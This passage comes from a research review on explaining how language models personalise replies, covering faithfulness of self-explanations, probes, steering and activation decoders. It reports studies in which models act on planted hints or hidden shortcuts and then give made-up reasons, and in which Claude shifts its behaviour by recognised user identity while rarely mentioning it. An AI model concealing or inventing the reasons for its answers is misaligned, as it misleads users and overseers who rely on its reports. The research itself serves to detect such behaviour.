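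The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. An answer counted only if it gave the substance of the hint and presented it as the model's own reason, so vaguer admissions didn't count. Hao and colleagues also describe asking the question only when the item was missing, but their 30,000 follow-ups would cover every reply with a hint. If every reply did get a follow-up, some had no omission to explain, since DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its replies to plausible hints. This can't explain the low rates of Qwen3-8B, which left the item out of most of its lists.

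Models could be more forthcoming about ordinary personalisation than they were in this set-up. The vegetarian note is a statement about the user, and a model has no obvious reason to avoid mentioning it. All three models disclosed plausible reasons more often than hateful ones, which suggests that they withheld reasons partly to avoid offensive text.

Whether a model gives the real reason also seems to depend on where the relevant text appears. In a case study, Hao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a hateful instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model correctly answered that it had followed the user's request. When it was in the hidden instructions, where products often put memories, the model made up historical criteria instead. But those hidden instructions also told the model its thinking was private, which may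 have discouraged it from disclosing the reason.

A model might also detect that someone else wrote the planted thought, and so might not treat the hint as its own reason. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues) investigates whether frontier models can recognise text that researchers have inserted into their earlier turns, because such recognition could undermine experiments that depend on inserted text.

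Thought injection therefore shows that a model can act on a written reason and give a different one when asked, but it doesn't show how often this happens with memories. A designer could measure that by planting a harmless note, confirming with a counterfactual test that it changes the replies, and then asking the model why it answered that way.

### When the model recognises the user

Some current models behave differently when they recognise who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), a study from the AI research group Transluce. They worked mainly with Claude Code, which puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the model's context. They gave the model each user's identity through that address, the name of the working folder, and a memory file with the person's name and professional background.

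The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other replies, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

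With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own actions and 1.5 points less confident about solving the problems than with ordinary users. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower out of 10. These averages are small, but some names had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic. It was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often than average when they seemed to come from Askell, and 14 points more often when they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results measure how the model responds to a name, not anything about the people themselves.

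Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), according to another language model that checked for such mentions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left some mentions out. The trials also include some in which the name may have made no difference, so there may have been nothing to mention.

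A further test gives stronger evidence that even a complete transcript of Claude's reasoning might not have revealed the cause of the effect. When the researchers switched reasoning off, well-known AI figures still lowered Claude's confidence in its own actions by 1.1 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with reasoning on. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the written reasoning.

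In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered this kind of confidence in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models differed much more in how often they mentioned the user. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the more recent models, at 63%. The names with the largest effect also varied between models. In a full run with GLM-5.2, the name of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect, while Askell's ranked 45th.

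Conversely, a fact that appears in the model's reasoning may not have mattered. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how memories alter a model's reasoning, gives an example with the stored memory "I have a distinctive nose." The user asks how to suggest to a man with thinning hair that he should shave his head, and the model's reasoning brings up the user's nose. After further training, the reasoning followed the same steps as it did without the memory, but still mentioned the nose. A designer who searched the reasoning for stored facts would have flagged the nose as a cause, although it no longer changed the steps.

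### Reasons that come with recommendations

Recommendation systems often give a reason without being asked. For example, a shop may say that a product suits the customer's habits. Many researchers have trained models to write these reasons by imitating customer reviews. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that a review records a customer's opinion, not the system's reasons for recommending something. They collected explanations from several such models. One was "i 'm not a big fan of the store". Another, for a hotel, was "the pool is nice", which doesn't show that the pool influenced the recommendation or that the user likes to swim.

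The usual scores don't detect this problem because they compare the wording of an explanation with that of a real review, so a model can score well by sounding like a customer. A correct paraphrase can also score badly. In one of Sani and colleagues' examples, two sentences about the view from a rooftop bar at sunset scored 0.00 on BLEU, a common measure of matching words.

FIRE measures what influenced a prediction before generating an explanation. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and software groups them into categories. A separate program built from decision trees uses these categories to predict whether the user will like the item. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, then estimates how much each category contributed to the prediction, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a sentence. For example, it might write that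 a hotel suits the user because it has a good gym and exercise matters to them.

This makes the explanation much more likely to be faithful, but only to the decision-tree program. If a language model chooses the restaurants itself, explaining a separate program's prediction doesn't explain that choice.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, describes explanations that are true of the item but wrong for the user. In the main example, someone who likes warm, light-hearted films gets a recommendation for a prison drama. The film has themes of hope that might appeal to them, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which is what this user usually avoids. Wang calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation. It cites a feature f for which

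f ∉ Fᵤ and gᵤ(f) < τ

Here Fᵤ is the set of features the user has liked before, gᵤ(f) is how much the user would like feature f, and τ is the lowest value of gᵤ(f) that counts as a real preference. Nobody can observe gᵤ directly, so Wang estimates it from the user's history.

Wang's system, PURE, finds chains of facts connecting the film to things the user has enjoyed and keeps those that best match the user's interests. A language model then uses them to write the explanation. Wang presents this match with users' preferences as a kind of faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense it is closer to plausibility. Suppose the system had recommended the drama because of its realism. An explanation about hope would please the user more but be less faithful, while one about realism would put the user off but reveal that the system was wrong about the user's tastes.

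In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), Cao, Dombe and colleagues at the retailer Walmart asked whether the reasons a language model cites are good predictors of what customers buy. They gave the model 28 facts about a customer and a product, such as how often and how recently the customer had bought it. The model had to estimate the chance of another purchase, name the three most important facts and write a short explanation.

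The researchers then took two other programs, already trained to rank products, and replaced the three cited facts with typical values. If the facts carried useful information, the rankings should get worse. The table shows the drop in precision, in percentage points, for one of these programs, which is built from decision trees. Precision is the share of the program's top three suggestions that customers went on to buy.

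| Facts replaced | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Walmart's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.36 | −1.45 | 2.51 |
| Three cited by GPT-4o | 4.71 | 0.00 | 3.94 |
| Three cited by GPT-4o with a revised prompt | 4.35 | −1.45 | 13.98 |
| Three chosen by SHAP for this program | 5.07 | 2.17 | 12.19 |

GPT-4o's choices mattered almost as much as SHAP's on the Instacart grocery data, but not at all on the Dunnhumby data. The revised prompt, which also showed how each value compared with others, made a large difference on Walmart's data but not on the other two sets. Each column covers only 100 customers, so small differences mean little, but a designer can't assume that a good result on one shop's data will hold for another's.

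In 3,599 explanations for Instacart customers, 99.6% of the numbers matched the data. A customer who checked the claim "You bought this in 4 of your last 6 orders" would usually find it correct and might reasonably trust the explanation, even where purchase frequency predicted the next order poorly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the numbers against the data can't show whether the cited facts produced the language model's own estimate.

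Designers can automate the check on facts about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used a language model to extract every claim a personalised reply made about the user and compare it with what the user had revealed. The same check could catch a false answer such as "Because you told me you are vegetarian" if the checker had the original conversation. If it had only the stored note, it would find the claim well supported.

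### Models that report their own preferences

Models do better in some experiments that ask for a specific, measurable fact about how they decide. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models couldn't have guessed. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher total:

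score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i, between −100 and 100, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

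The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the share of the variation that the reports account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 29% to 55%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is a correlation of about 0.80.

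The training also helped with preferences the models already had. When they chose for characters they had not been trained on, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result is promising for systems that train extra weights for each user, since designers can't read those weights directly. A designer could ask the adjusted model how much it values price, quiet or meat-free menus and get a rough answer. But Plunkett and colleagues measured general tendencies across many choices, and averaged up to ten answers to each question. A model that correctly reports a strong preference for quiet restaurants may still be wrong about why it rejected a particular one. The researchers also point out that learning the preferences may have taught the models to describe them without examining their own workings.

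### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model had privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider lacked, designers would have a reason to prefer its account of why it adapted to another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic interpretability study, provides some evidence for such access. Conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invention, so the researchers put the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. In certain situations, models detected the concept and named it correctly.

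In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer several kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One was whether Llama's answer would change if part of the input were removed, which is what a designer asks about the vegetarian note. Another was what a given pattern in Llama's activations represented. The researchers got the correct answers from experiments and existing analysis tools, then compared how well different models learned to give them.

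Llama generally explained itself better than other models explained it. After training, it scored 76 out of 100 for describing its activation patterns, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B, a similar-sized model from another family. One method of getting descriptions from Llama without this training scored only 40.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this kind of advantage comes from the models' design. Every model represents information in its own format, so another model needs a translation to interpret its activations. Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this view. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 when it learned the translation from scratch and 74 when the researchers trained a translation first. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, scored 77. But the larger model remained well behind on activations unlike those in its training, so this translation did not remove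 the whole advantage.

There is also more direct evidence against privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes a study in which models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted other models'. It also reports that a program with no access to a model's activations can pass standard tests of putting them into words.

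In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the question on behaviour closer to ordinary use. Their software, CHIVE, looks for unexpected replies, mostly to real users' requests, and runs 5 to 15 counterfactual tests on each. In one case, a user wanted a light comedy and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When CHIVE changed it to "I love being accepted", the model wrote a comedy.

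The researchers used thousands of these tests to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The training also worked on new conversations and on a different type of test, in which someone plants a hint about the right answer. However, the trained models did no better overall than Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, and vice versa. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that the models had privileged access to the causes of their own behaviour.

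Training models to give open-ended explanations was less successful. In the test with planted hints, a large Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% at saying whether the hint had changed its answer, but the small one didn't improve. On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

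Models' explanations of their own behaviour have therefore been most accurate when the question was narrow and the model had been trained on answers that researchers had checked. Without such training, the explanations were more accurate when the reason was harmless or came from the user's own message. They were least reliable when the model was asked an open-ended "why" question about a reason it might avoid repeating.

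A designer investigating the birthday request would do better to ask, "Would your list have included a steakhouse if the note about the user's diet had been absent?" A second model with the same transcript could answer that too. If the designer also asks for other possible causes, either model may suggest one worth testing, such as a phrase in the request that nobody had thought important. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one of their full investigations costs roughly $1 to $2.

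## Can a model's picture of the user be read from its internals?

A laboratory that has a model's weights can record the model's activations while it processes the birthday request, rather than relying on the model's own account. It can then look for signs in the activations that the model represents the user as a vegetarian. In principle, this could reveal an inferred picture of the user that appears in no memory list and that the model omits from its written reasoning, as Claude usually omitted the names in Zhong and colleagues' study.

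Activations contain a lot of information about users. It is harder to show that the model has inferred anything from it, and harder still to show that the inference changed a reply.

### How probes and steering work

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer revises a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that several of these studies use, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat the list, h, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the model represents a user's diet in a simple way, the points from conversations with vegetarians will tend to lie in a different part of the space from those of other users.

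To train a probe, a researcher collects conversations labelled "vegetarian" or "other", runs the model on each one, and records h at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The training then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups:

P(vegetarian | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used to train it. Training and testing the probe don't change the model.

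Steering uses similar recordings to alter the model's behaviour. One common method takes the average activations of the two groups, μ_veg and μ_other, and adds the difference between them while the model is working on a new request:

h′ = h + α(μ_veg − μ_other)

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the steakhouses disappear from the list as α rises, this direction can affect the reply. But almost any large disturbance changes a model's output, so the researcher also has to test random directions of the same length. They should also check whether the change has altered the model's representation of other traits, such as the user's income.

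A probe alone can't show that a model has a picture of the user or that it uses one. If a user mentions tofu, the activations will carry some trace of the word, and a probe can use that trace to guess the user's diet. The model may still not use that information when choosing restaurants.

### A dashboard for users, and a word count that did as well

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to build TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed people a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change an estimate, and the dashboard would steer the model to match. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent and improved users' experience. The probes looked very accurate, scoring between 94% and 98% on Llama-2-Chat, the model behind the chatbot.

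An October 2026 reanalysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), changed what those scores appear to mean. A program that only counted short sequences in the text of the conversations, with no access to activations, guessed the same traits with scores between 92% and 98%. Every score from the probes that read users' traits fell within the margin of error of the program's. The program did just as well when given only the user's side of the conversation.

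Garg proposes judging every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the text can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A probe can add evidence only in the gap between them:

share of gap recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 96%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scores 97%. The probe has recovered a quarter of the gap, but if its score is off by one point, the true share could be zero or a half, so the result means very little.

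Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given trait, and they were full of clues. An "older" user might mention grandchildren and retirement, for example. The chatbot needs such words to reply, so its activations have to carry traces of them, and a probe could detect those traces even if the chatbot never combined them into a judgement about age. If the chatbot did form that judgement, the probe's scores would be the same, because the word counts were already so accurate that a probe had almost no room to do better. The reanalysis concerns only the reading of traits, not whether steering changed the chatbot's replies.

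A better test would use conversations where clues from the training data no longer help. When Garg trained word-count classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. A probe that kept its accuracy across that change would be more impressive. Garg found a result of this kind in earlier research on whether models represent truth. Word-count classifiers trained on statements comparing numbers did no better than chance at judging Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

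### Reading and rewriting a model's assumptions

A designer investigating a complaint needs to know what the model inferred about the user, which may be wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore use the model's own answers as the labels. They give a model a conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it assigns to each option. They call these probabilities the model's beliefs. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. To reduce the effect of wording and order, they ask about each attribute in at least four ways, reorder the options and average the results.

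The next step compresses these beliefs into a short list of numbers. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, whose weights stay fixed. The teacher reads conversation c, and a "read map" A reduces its activations at one layer, h_T, to a user vector of 128 numbers:

v(c) = A h_T(c)

The student sees only a question about the user, never the conversation. A "write map" B converts the user vector back to full size and adds it to the student's activations:

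h̃_S = h_S + B v(c)

Training adjusts only A and B. For each attribute, it compares the beliefs b that the model gave with the conversation in view and the student's answers b̂, and tries to minimise the average of

D_KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

where k runs over the options. This quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Everything the student knows about the conversation has to pass through the 128 numbers, so training pushes A to keep what matters for the questions and B to put it where it affects the answers.

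Holmov and colleagues trained the maps for three open models, each with seven or eight billion weights. They used about 58,000 texts, minus some they kept for testing. About 27,000 of the texts were real conversations with chatbots, and the rest were adversarial prompts, which added kinds of users who are rare in ordinary chats.

On Llama-3.1-8B, probes recovered the model's most likely answer almost as often from the compressed user vector (77%) as from the full activations (80%), compared with 41% from random vectors. The study doesn't compare these results with predictions from word counts, so it also leaves open Garg's question about how much the text alone reveals.

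The steering results are more informative. For each pair of values, such as "low income" and "middle income", the researchers subtracted one value's average user vector from the other's and added the result through the write map. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between the full activations, and with random vectors of the same size. The table shows the share of the model's answers about the user that flipped at each method's best strength.

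| Model | Learned user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The figures for Llama come from 4,300 tests across 86 pairs of values. The write map, B, contributed to the result. Replacing it with a random map while keeping the same user vector made steering less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs.

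The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because training optimised A and B for the same kind of multiple-choice question that the test used. Ordinary steering had no such training. For normal replies, the evidence on personalisation consists of examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes or travel suggestions that become cheaper when the vector shifts from middle to low income. Nobody has yet counted how often such changes occur.

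Steering one attribute also changed others. On Llama, it flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of this may reflect associations in the model, possibly between low income and less education. But a designer who lowers the income setting and gets cheaper hotel recommendations can't be sure that income was the reason.

The questions may also shape the beliefs. Across versions of a question, the three models gave their most common answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average. A model that has to choose among five political orientations will also choose one even if politics played no part in its choice of restaurant.

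A side result was that the user vectors were very similar across conversations. The average vector represented a man from Europe with a middle income and no strong political views, though the models assigned low confidence to most of these assumptions. Holmov and colleagues think this default probably reflects the conversations they used. If a model does start from such a default, a reply that seems to misjudge a user may not be based on anything the user said.

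### Probes trained on stated traits miss inferred ones

Creating training data that states a user's trait is much easier than finding natural conversations that imply it. Holmov and colleagues tested this shortcut by putting a sentence about the user in front of an ordinary request. In one example, the user mentions being short of money and then asks why people have to file tax returns. They trained probes on 15,000 such examples and compared these probes with ones trained on natural conversations. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and use macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Guessing would score about 0.34.

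| Probe trained on | Tested on stated traits | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated traits | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The probes that scored nearly perfectly in the first test were of little use on natural conversations, and the same was true for the other two models. Part of the drop may come from a change in what counts as correct. In the first test, the right answer is the trait in the added sentence, while in the second it is whatever the model answered about the user. Even so, probes trained on natural conversations dropped much less when tested on conversations with an added sentence. Their scores did not fall on Llama, and fell from 0.72 to 0.58 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.70 to 0.65 on OLMo-3-7B.

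A laboratory might therefore train a diet probe on sentences like "I'm a vegetarian", find that it works well, but miss cases where the model has inferred a diet from weeks of questions about lentils. The dashboard's training data probably had the same weakness, since its role-played users were written to reveal their traits.

### A signal that grows with the change in recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, start with the change in the model's reply and look for something inside the model that accompanies it. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that covered the same topics in the same order. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games. The other version had neutral details instead.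 Neither version named the group, and both ended with a request for five films.

The researchers used 50 matched sets for each of nine groups, defined by race, gender or age, and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and what share of the films GPT-4o classified as associated with the group. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations on all five models, while cues for White users had no significant effect on any.

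For the internal signal, the researchers subtracted the activations A for the neutral version from those for the version with cues, and divided the size of the difference by the size of the activations for the film request alone:

s = ‖A(cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

They found the layers that carried the effect by copying activations from one run into the other, then measured the signal at those layers. The signal tended to be larger when the recommendations had changed more. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian users on Llama-3-8B. Many others were much lower, and the correlation was usually weak where the cues hardly changed which films were recommended.

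When a conversation contained cues for two groups, such as a race and a gender, the internal signals roughly added up. If v_A and v_B are the differences in activations for each kind of cue alone, the researchers could approximate the difference for both together as

v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

On Llama, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas exact addition would give 1 for both. Across all the models and pairs of traits, the approximation left about 35% of the length of v_AB unexplained. Using only one kind of cue left about 56% unexplained, so the models' activations seem to contain information from both kinds.

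By contrast, when the cues were combined, the recommended films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each kind of cue alone. This may be because a list of five films has limited room to change, but Yan and colleagues leave the cause open. A designer therefore couldn't predict the reply from two internal measurements alone, even if both were accurate. The same problem arises with overlapping memories, whose separate effects don't add up to their joint effect.

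Yan and colleagues then tried to take the signal out. For a direction v̂ of length 1 associated with a trait, they changed the activations to

h′ = h − α(v̂ · h)v̂

Setting α to 1 removes exactly the part of h that points along v̂. In one test on Qwen3-8B with α at 5, the share of films associated with the user's race fell by 12.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of a film per list. Changing a random direction made almost no difference. Measured by the films' plots, the method reduced the effect of the cues on this model by up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

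With α at 5, the method reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, so these large effects don't show how the reply would have looked without the signal. The method also wasn't always selective. It significantly reduced the films associated with the target trait in seven of 18 settings with two kinds of cue, and it left the other trait unaffected in only three of those seven.

Yan and colleagues also caution that the experiment can't show whether the signal represents the user or the topic of conversation. A user who talks about playground games may get children's films because the model has inferred that the user is a child, or just because the conversation was about children's games. The user would get the same films either way, but the two causes need different fixes.

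### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, so probes will miss an error in the model's picture of the user's diet unless one was trained for diet. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations or answer questions about them.

In 2025, a Transluce team led by Dami Choi published decoders for reading a model's assumptions about the user. A decoder is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions such as whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender. The decoders were trained on conversations in which several of the studied model's answers reflected the same assumption about the user. As with the beliefs in Holmov and colleagues' work, the labels came from the model's behaviour, not from facts about real people.

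A decoder of this kind may give a fluent answer without showing what it was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, add a step that people can inspect. An encoder first reduces the activations for each token to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768 and passes only those to the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its selection of concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer. Separate software writes a short description of each concept.

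The researchers trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. It matched a decoder that read the full activations. In one example, a hidden instruction identifies the user as a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's message, which doesn't mention gender, so it can't get the answer just by detecting a word there. But the instruction did state the trait outright, and Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that success with stated traits may not carry over to inferred ones.

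The concepts aren't always easy to interpret. For the woman, they included one for words such as "she" and "girl". In a similar example with a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their system could reveal information the model did not disclose. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers it couldn't work out, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the request as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model tended to cite a mathematical trick. Decoders reading its activations were much more likely than the model to report the shortcut. The version without the 16-concept limit gave the best results, but it is also the hardest to check.

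Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions or labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation h into a passage of text z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

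‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. In the finished systems, the text was enough to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers start the training with summaries of ordinary passages to make the text readable, and then check the results in several ways. In tests with known answers, the explanations became more informative as training went on, and they picked up traits such as a user's gender or occupation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model reading the original conversation would probably do well on all these tests. This is Garg's problem again, since the conversation itself may give the answer away.

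A stronger check edits the explanation and looks for a matching change in behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a starving rabbit, and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were garbled.

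The explanations also contain many false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. In the explanation "the user is a vegetarian who cancelled a booking in Leeds", the diet is more likely to be right than the booking, especially if it also appears in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

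One investigation comes very close to explaining a change in how a model treated a user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case Russian. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker writing in a second language, even before the most obvious clue in the message, a mention of vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language of the reply well before the model began to write it.

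This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign messages paired with untranslated replies. The explanations alone could have been plausible and wrong, which is the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, but here they led to evidence that people could check without relying on the explanations. They also led the researchers to the reason the model was making its assumption about the user, which a user's memory list could not have shown.

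### Tracing a circuit

Another way to explain a reply is to find the parts of the network that produced it. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build circuits from single neurons, each of which is a number computed inside a layer. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output and keep those that contribute most.

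They then check the circuit by switching off everything else, which they do by setting the other neurons to their average values. Let m measure how strongly the model prefers the right word. The circuit's score is

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers also do the reverse and switch off only the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour if nothing important is missing. On a grammar task that requires the model to choose between "is" and "are", about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B came close to passing both tests perfectly.

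In another example, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not, even though its description fitted the task just as well.

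A circuit that passes these tests is better supported than a written explanation that merely sounds right. Arora and colleagues have also begun to apply the method to how models represent users. But both tests concern a single next word with a known right answer, while a list of restaurants has many words and no single right answer. The researchers also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

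### A proposed mirror for users

So far, mostly researchers have used these methods. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* describes a hypothetical interface, Latent Mirror, that would extend the idea of the 2024 dashboard to ordinary users with long conversation histories. In its example, someone asks why their assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and shorter walking routes. Latent Mirror would search their past conversations and the model's activations, and suggest that the model had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom they once mentioned in passing. The user could then suppress that inference and compare the replies.

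Nobody has built this interface, and the paper presents it as speculation. Each step would depend on a method with known weaknesses. The interface might name the wrong illness, or change other things when it suppresses the inference. The paper also describes a privacy risk, because a readable record of what a model has inferred about someone's health would be valuable to advertisers. According to the paper, an interface that reports what the model "believes" may also encourage users to see intentions where there are only statistical patterns.

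### From a represented trait to a changed reply

Most designers who build on another company's model can't record activations, but parts of these studies need only text or probabilities. Holmov and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are the easiest to reuse. A designer can take the logged context of the birthday request, add a question about the user's diet, and read the probability of each option. If the interface returns only text, the designer can ask many times and count the answers. Varying the wording and the order of the options is worthwhile because both can affect the result.

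The designer can also use matched conversations, keeping the topics of a conversation but swapping the details that hint at a trait, and then compare the two sets of recommendations. Another easy test is to add an instruction to ignore the user's demographics, although this can backfire, as it did with Mistral.

A designer could also study an open model instead of the closed one, but only to get ideas. Holmov and colleagues' three models agreed on the most common answer for just 8 of the 13 attributes. When the researchers translated user vectors between two models that had disagreed about the user, the second model's picture of the user changed to match the first's only a little over half the time.

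None of this shows that an assumption about the user's diet removed the steakhouses. A high probability for "vegetarian" means the model gives that answer when asked, and a probe shows that the information is present in the activations. The model might have produced the same list without that assumption.

Steering provides stronger evidence, but what it shows depends on whether the laboratory adds or removes a signal. If the laboratory adds a "vegetarian" signal to a neutral conversation and steakhouses disappear from the replies, it has shown that the signal can have that effect. To show that the signal had that effect in the user's case, the laboratory has to start from the original context, remove the signal, and generate enough replies to see whether steakhouses return more often than they do after an equally large random change. It also has to check that removing the signal hasn't changed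 how the model represents the user's budget.

If the steakhouses don't return, the diet may still have been the cause, because the model could hold the same information in another direction or at another layer. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still find a trait after they had removed its signal. If the steakhouses do return, the laboratory still doesn't know whether the information about the diet came from the stored note or from something in the birthday request itself. To find out, someone has to delete the note and run the request again.

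## Can a system be built so that its adaptations are explainable from the start?

Designers can avoid some of this investigation by making the system base its decisions on information that people can read. If the restaurant assistant based its suggestions only on a short written profile, the user could find the line "user is strictly vegetarian", delete it and get the steakhouses back. The profile would be scrutable, unlike ChatGPT's memory summary, which is readable but may leave out details that ChatGPT uses.

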